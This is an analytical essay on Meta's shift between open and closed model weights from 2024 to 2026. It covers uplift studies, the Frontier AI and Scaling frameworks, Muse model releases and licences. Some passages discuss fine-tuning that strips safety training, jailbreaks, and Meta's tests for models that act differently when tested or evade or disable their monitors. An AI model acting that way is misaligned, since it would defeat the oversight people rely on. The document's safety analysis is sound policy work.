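This is the best evidence that a safeguard can last in open weights, but the attack used little compute. By the rule of thumb for training compute, it took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/44,000 of the number Meta used for LLaMA 65B, and a government or a large company could use far more. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking than to biology, because finding a software flaw takes much the same skills whether the user means to fix it or exploit it. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) lists data filtering among the company's protections but doesn't specify what is removed.

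### The uplift studies of 2024

If safeguards in the weights may not last, the decision to release a model has to be based on what it could do without them. Meta tested Llama 3.1 before release with two studies of uplift, the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they could get from other tools. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports both studies.

For the study of cyberattacks, Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each tried a hacking challenge using only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty using the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. Meta found no significant increase in the number of attack phases that either group completed with the model.

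Meta tested whether Llama 3 would help people plan chemical or biological attacks. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use the internet, and the rest could also use a Llama 3 model that could search and run code. Specialists graded the plans. Meta found that access to Llama 3 brought no significant improvement, either overall or when it analyzed the 70B and 405B models, or the chemical and biological scenarios, separately. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

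"No significant uplift" means that chance could explain the difference Meta saw, not that the model gave no help. In a group of 31 people, a success rate of about one third has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 16 percentage points, so a study this small can miss a moderate benefit. Meta compared each hacker with their own earlier performance, which removes some of the noise. But everyone worked without the model first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result. The weapons study measured written plans, and a model might help more or less with working out why a step failed in the laboratory.

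The studies also tested the models as people could use them in mid-2024, but anyone with a copy can later fine-tune it or connect it to better tools. Still, the studies provided more direct evidence than most participants in the debate had at the time. That evidence gave Meta no reason to withhold Llama 3.1, though it does not carry over to stronger models.

### The first release rules

In February 2025, 20 months after the two senators had asked about such a policy, Meta published its first release rules, the Frontier AI Framework. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta promised to act on two danger levels:

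- A model was "critical" if it would uniquely enable an attack that could end in catastrophe, and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned deployment. Meta would stop developing it until it could make it less dangerous.
- A model was "high" risk if it gave significant uplift towards such an attack without being enough to enable it. Meta would not release it until mitigations had reduced the risk to "moderate".

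Meta called the framework a first iteration and said it expected to revise it. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interpreted the rules to mean that Meta would not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, and would offer such a model through an interface only with decent protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safety training. But the post argued that Meta could easily avoid ever having to stop development by defining the planned deployment more narrowly, or by pointing to a mitigation so severe that it would make the model safe but far less useful.

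The author also objected that Meta measured uplift against existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet. If another company had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could release its own, so the rule did not stop risk from building up over a series of releases. The word "uniquely" also set a high bar, since few tools are the only way to do something.

Meta's mitigations were also vague. They included fine-tuning, misuse filtering, sanctions screening, blocking by location and staged release, but the list alone does not specify how well any of them must work. Filtering, screening and blocking require control over who uses the model and how, and Meta gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

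### The 2026 rules

Meta replaced these rules on 7 April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The main test for both danger levels became whether a model could "substantially contribute" to an attack, which Meta defines as being a material factor in it. This test is easier to meet than "uniquely enable", so more models should count as dangerous.

At the same time, Meta softened the wording of the consequences. "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The old rules already let Meta release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk, so the practical change is smaller than the change in wording. But much now depends on how Meta judges its mitigations, and the new rules are more specific about this.

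To assess cyberattack risk, Meta first gives the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking puzzles. If the model's success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower". This first test is sensitive because a model with only about a 13% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). A model that reaches 75% in any category goes on to realistic tests, and Meta may rate it "high" if, for instance, it breaks into a simulated corporate network without setting off an alarm.

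The standards for safeguards are looser. Meta's illustrative standard requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of questions that could assist biological weapons development, and at least 40% of the time when testers use known tricks to get around its safeguards. Meta says it may raise these figures for riskier models.

The new rules also cover loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. Meta tests whether a model could speed up AI research beyond the company's ability to evaluate the results, behave differently when it detects a test, or evade or disable the systems that monitor it. The tests begin with simpler abilities, such as reliably completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Meta's example standards for models at that level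 are also lenient, requiring a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents.

Meta treats open weights more strictly than closed access. When it tests a closed model's safeguards, it assumes an attacker can only send prompts. For open weights, or for a closed model that customers can fine-tune, it assumes the attacker can also retrain the model. Before testing such a model, Meta also trains it further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most that anyone could get out of it. This partly answers the objection that safety training does not last. Several of Meta's other precautions against cyber misuse, such as rate limits, identity checks and abuse monitoring, work only on a service that somebody controls.

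Meta considers loss of control about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including use inside the company, whereas it expects weapons and cyberattacks to come mainly from outsiders misusing a model. If Meta is right, keeping the weights private does little by itself to prevent loss of control.

The April rules let either Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk approve a release. In August, Meta added a review by the board.

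### The clearance of Muse Spark Open

Meta has applied these rules to both closed and open models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the risks of the first Muse Spark, a closed model launched in April 2026, acceptable for use within the Meta AI product. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Muse Spark 1.1 was high-risk before mitigations, though not for loss of control. Meta released it in July because several layers of mitigation had reduced every risk to "moderate or lower". With a closed model, those layers can include filters and monitoring on Meta's servers.

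In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model whose model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October, is a harder case because it is an open-weight version of Muse Spark. Meta evaluated it under its release rules, by then called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met the thresholds for release and that Meta gave it extra safety training because open weights "carry their own considerations". The announcement refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

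Extra safety training helps people who use the model as Meta intended, but it is weak protection against the particular risk of open weights, because fine-tuning can remove it. The announcement does not give the model's risk rating before mitigations or the result of any test in which attackers retrained it. If the risk before mitigations was moderate or lower, even after Meta's testers had done their best to make the model dangerous, the release did not depend on lasting safeguards. If the risk before mitigations was high, as it was for Muse Spark 1.1, Meta would need to show that the safeguards survive retraining, which a high refusal rate does not establish.

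Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

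## How Meta moved to closed models and partly back

More than two years earlier, Zuckerberg had allowed for keeping a model like Muse Wonder closed. On the day Meta released Llama 3, in April 2024, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was inclined to keep releasing models openly, but that Meta would not do so if a model's abilities changed in kind and Meta felt it would be irresponsible to release it. He found it hard to define such a change in advance. He thought a bad behaviour that Meta could mitigate would not count, since every product has some. His letter three months later argued for openness without dwelling on this condition.

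### Llama 4 and the new laboratory

On 5 April 2025 Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. It also previewed a third, Behemoth, which had about two trillion parameters and was still in training.

Meta advertised that an experimental chat version of Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Developers soon noticed that they could not download this version. Meta had tuned it for conversation, and it gave longer, chattier answers than the public model. The public Maverick ranked around thirty-second when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times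 that the results had been "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different tests. The episode supports one of Zuckerberg's arguments, because outsiders could catch the discrepancy only by running the public weights.

Meta never released Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer and head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By mid-July the division's leaders had discussed dropping Behemoth and building a closed model, according to The New York Times.

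In his letter "Personal Superintelligence", published on 30 July, Zuckerberg promised to share the benefits of superintelligence widely, but said the technology would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source. On a call with investors the same day, he denied that his thinking had changed much. He added that some models were becoming too big for most people to run, so releasing them might mainly help Meta's competitors.

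In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta was working on a model code-named Avocado and might launch it in the spring as a closed model that it would sell access to. Meta was training Avocado partly on the outputs of other companies' open-weight models, including Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Muse Spark

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include new open models. Muse Spark led on some health tests and some tests that mix text with images, but *Life After Llama*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, judged it weak at coding and at agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps with tools.

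Meta began selling access in July. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1*, linked the paid tier for developers to Meta's search for ways to earn money from AI. Several more models followed quickly:

| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | Closed at first, open from 15 October as Muse Spark Open |
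| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed |

### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and Meta designed it for agents that run on a user's own computer. PyTorch's *Fast, On Device Agentic AI with Muse Glimmer on ExecuTorch* (2026) describes it as distilled from Muse Spark. According to an account published by IT-Online, Meta used logit distillation, which trains the smaller model on the probabilities the stronger model gives to every possible next token. For "The capital of Australia is", the stronger model might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 8%. Ordinary distillation would show the smaller model only "Canberra", while logit distillation shows it all the probabilities, so it also learns which wrong answers are close.

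Meta then trained Glimmer on longer texts and on examples of agents performing tasks. In the last phase, it used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and on-policy distillation, in which the small model generates answers and the large one corrects them. Such distillation lets Meta share some of a closed model's ability without releasing the model.

### Muse Spark Open and active parameters

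Muse Spark Open is far larger. Meta says it has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. Like Llama 4, it uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which parts of the network are divided into many blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them to process each token.

Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, because any expert may be needed next, while active parameters determine how much computation each token takes. At about two operations per active parameter, Muse Spark Open needs 84 billion operations to produce a token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token and needs 810 billion. The newer model is twice as big but needs roughly a tenth of the computation per token.

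This design lets Muse Spark Open run on two desktop computers. Meta worked with Apple to fit it on a pair of Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The weights would fill 1,632 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so they have to be compressed to about ten bits per parameter or less. Each machine can read 1.2 terabytes of memory a second. At one byte per parameter, that limits a single machine to roughly 28 tokens a second if it reads only the 42 billion active parameters for each token, which is fast enough for a person to work with. If it had to read all 816 billion, the limit would be about one and a half tokens a second. Meta reports using the pair to fix bugs in an iPhone app and to edit video. Two top-end workstations are still too expensive for most households, but this setup partly answers Zuckerberg's worry about models too big for others to use.

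### The licences

Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the legal notices. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed this licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. For Muse Spark Open, Meta wrote its own Muse Model License. Nathan Lambert had seen a wish for control in the Llama 2 terms. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), he found that the new licence contained nearly every restriction he had criticised in earlier open-weight licences.

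| | Llama 3.1 | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a separate licence | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release | Nobody | Companies that deploy it and make over $20 million a month |
| Label on products | "Built with Llama" | None | "Built with Muse" |
| List of forbidden uses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training other models on its outputs | Allowed, if their names begin with "Llama" | Allowed | Legally unclear |

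The Muse licence's limit of $20 million in monthly revenue affects many more companies than Llama's limit did, because many mid-sized companies take in $240 million a year. The limit applies to revenue from the whole business, including parts unrelated to AI. The licence does allow internal research and internal applications.

The terms also cover the model's outputs. Lambert thinks this makes it unclear whether developers can safely use those outputs as training data, a question Meta had settled in developers' favour with Llama 3.1. He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious breaches. He is probably right about small developers, but a large company's lawyers are less likely to rely on lax enforcement.

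### How far behind the open model is

Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta's PyTorch team, dates the closed version to August, so Meta waited between 45 and 75 days to open it. The delay gave Meta roughly a two-month lead, which Zuckerberg had called "incredibly valuable" in his August essay. By the time the weights came out, Meta had also launched Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder.

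Some observers suspected that the safety training had damaged the model, because it scored below version 1.3. Lambert thought the comparison should be with version 1.2. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many benchmarks, the open version scored only about one point below version 1.2.

He called it the strongest American open-weight model by some margin, and placed it as follows against Chinese ones:

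- ahead of GLM 5.2, from Zhipu AI
- near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash
- behind GLM 5.3, released on 18 August, and Kimi K3, released on 16 July

The best American open-weight model in mid-October trailed a Chinese one that had been available for three months, but Lambert estimated that the week's American releases had roughly halved the gap. Excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, he counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models better than the best Western one.

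Meta may have had a stronger model to release openly. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, Wang said the model was ahead of any current Chinese model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim but warns that such comparisons are hard to check. Version 1.3 has the same base model as Muse Spark Open and differs in its later training. If Wang was right, Meta could have taken the lead among open-weight models by releasing 1.3's weights.

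In September Meta had not decided whether to open version 1.3. The October release of version 1.2 did not settle the question, because Meta had already promised that release in August. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) nevertheless treated it as Meta's answer. In mid-October people could still use 1.3 only through Meta's services. Muse Wonder seemed more certain to stay closed, given Wang's general rule against opening the strongest models, though Wang promised to keep releasing good open ones.

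### Where Europe's exemption stops

Constantin argued that Europe's AI Act rewards this split between open and closed models. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they carry "systemic risk", in which case every obligation applies whatever the licence. It presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that, so a fully open licence would not have exempted it either.

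The argument fits Glimmer better than Muse Spark Open. Apache 2.0 is the kind of licence the exemption was written for, and a 30-billion-parameter model can stay below the threshold. Muse Spark Open probably fails on its licence alone, because the Commission requires unrestricted use and the Muse licence limits use by revenue and purpose. It might fail on computation too. In the rule of thumb for training compute, a mixture of experts counts only its active parameters:

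6 × (42 × 10⁹) × tokens = 10²⁵, which gives about 40 trillion tokens.

That is two and a half times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Meta did not give the number of training tokens in its announcement. Whatever the number is, the exemption is at most a small part of the reason to release this model.

### Revenue, competition or safety

There is good evidence that money influenced the move to closed models. Meta started charging developers within three months of launching Muse Spark, and it now sells subscriptions to Muse Code, its programming tool. A day after Muse Wonder launched, the price-tracking page *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed it at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. An agent that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 would therefore cost its user $6, compared with about $1.70 on Muse Spark 1.3. If Meta published Wonder's weights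 under an Apache licence, any hosting company could undercut those prices.

The revenue limit in the Muse licence also lets Meta give a model away and still earn some income from it. Lambert says other developers use such limits to negotiate a share of what hosting companies earn from reselling their models. Zuckerberg had already told Patel in 2024 that cloud companies reselling Llama should share the revenue with Meta.

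Competition explains more of the timing of both moves. Meta moved towards closed models after Llama 4 had disappointed and while other companies could learn from anything it published. By August 2026 the competitive pressure had changed. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributed the return to open weights to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses that wanted control over their models. Chinese companies were meeting much of this demand. Wang said that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that they should be American, an argument similar to Clegg's in 2024. Lambert has found that Western open-weight models are adopted far more widely than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so Meta can gain users without having the best model.

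Safety's role is harder to assess, because Wang gave "both safety and capabilities" as the reasons for holding back the strongest models. But safety alone does not explain the releases well. Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed even though it was weak at coding and the company had judged its risks acceptable, then opened a later version built for coding and agents.

Some evidence suggests that safety affected how Meta released its models. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra training before publishing the weights, which may account for part of the delay. It also launched Muse Spark 1.3 without its most intensive reasoning mode, and said in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) that the mode would follow after more safety testing. A developer can stage a release this way only while it controls the model. Meta's rule against opening its most powerful models is also what one would expect from Zuckerberg's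 2024 reservation, if Meta thinks the change in capability has arrived. But Meta has not identified the ability that makes Muse Wonder too dangerous to open, and a company protecting its revenue would adopt the same rule.

In September 2026 Zuckerberg told the Sources podcast that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. Constantin saw this as close to the opposite of Wang's policy. The statement and the policy are compatible if "release" means letting people use a model, since customers can pay for Muse Wonder. But in 2024 Zuckerberg had argued that people needed the weights so that no supplier could change the model or its terms. Muse Wonder's customers don't have that protection.

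### What became of the 2024 predictions

Zuckerberg's letter predicted that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025, but they did not. Meta did not release Behemoth, the model that might have competed for the lead, and built its next models under another name. In October 2026, Meta got close to the frontier with Muse Wonder, a closed model that was not part of the Llama family. *Muse Wonder* (2026) claims leading results on several tests of agents, memory and coding. Lambert ranked the model behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, about level with the best from OpenAI and Google.

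The letter also predicted that most developers would begin to use mainly open models with the release of Llama 3.1. That did not happen over the following year, at least among businesses. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that open models handled 13% of companies' AI work, down from 19% six months earlier. Demand for open models has since grown. Lambert describes hosting companies expanding rapidly and many businesses wanting to own their models, but he attributes this to the rapid improvement of Chinese models. Even if most developers do end up using mainly open models, Llama 3.1 will not look like the turning point.

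In 2024, Zuckerberg said Meta could afford to give Llama away because selling access to models was not its business. That description of Meta's business stopped being true in July 2026. He also suggested in 2024 that closed developers had a commercial motive for warning about open models. Meta now has the same motive when it cites safety as a reason to keep Muse Wonder closed.
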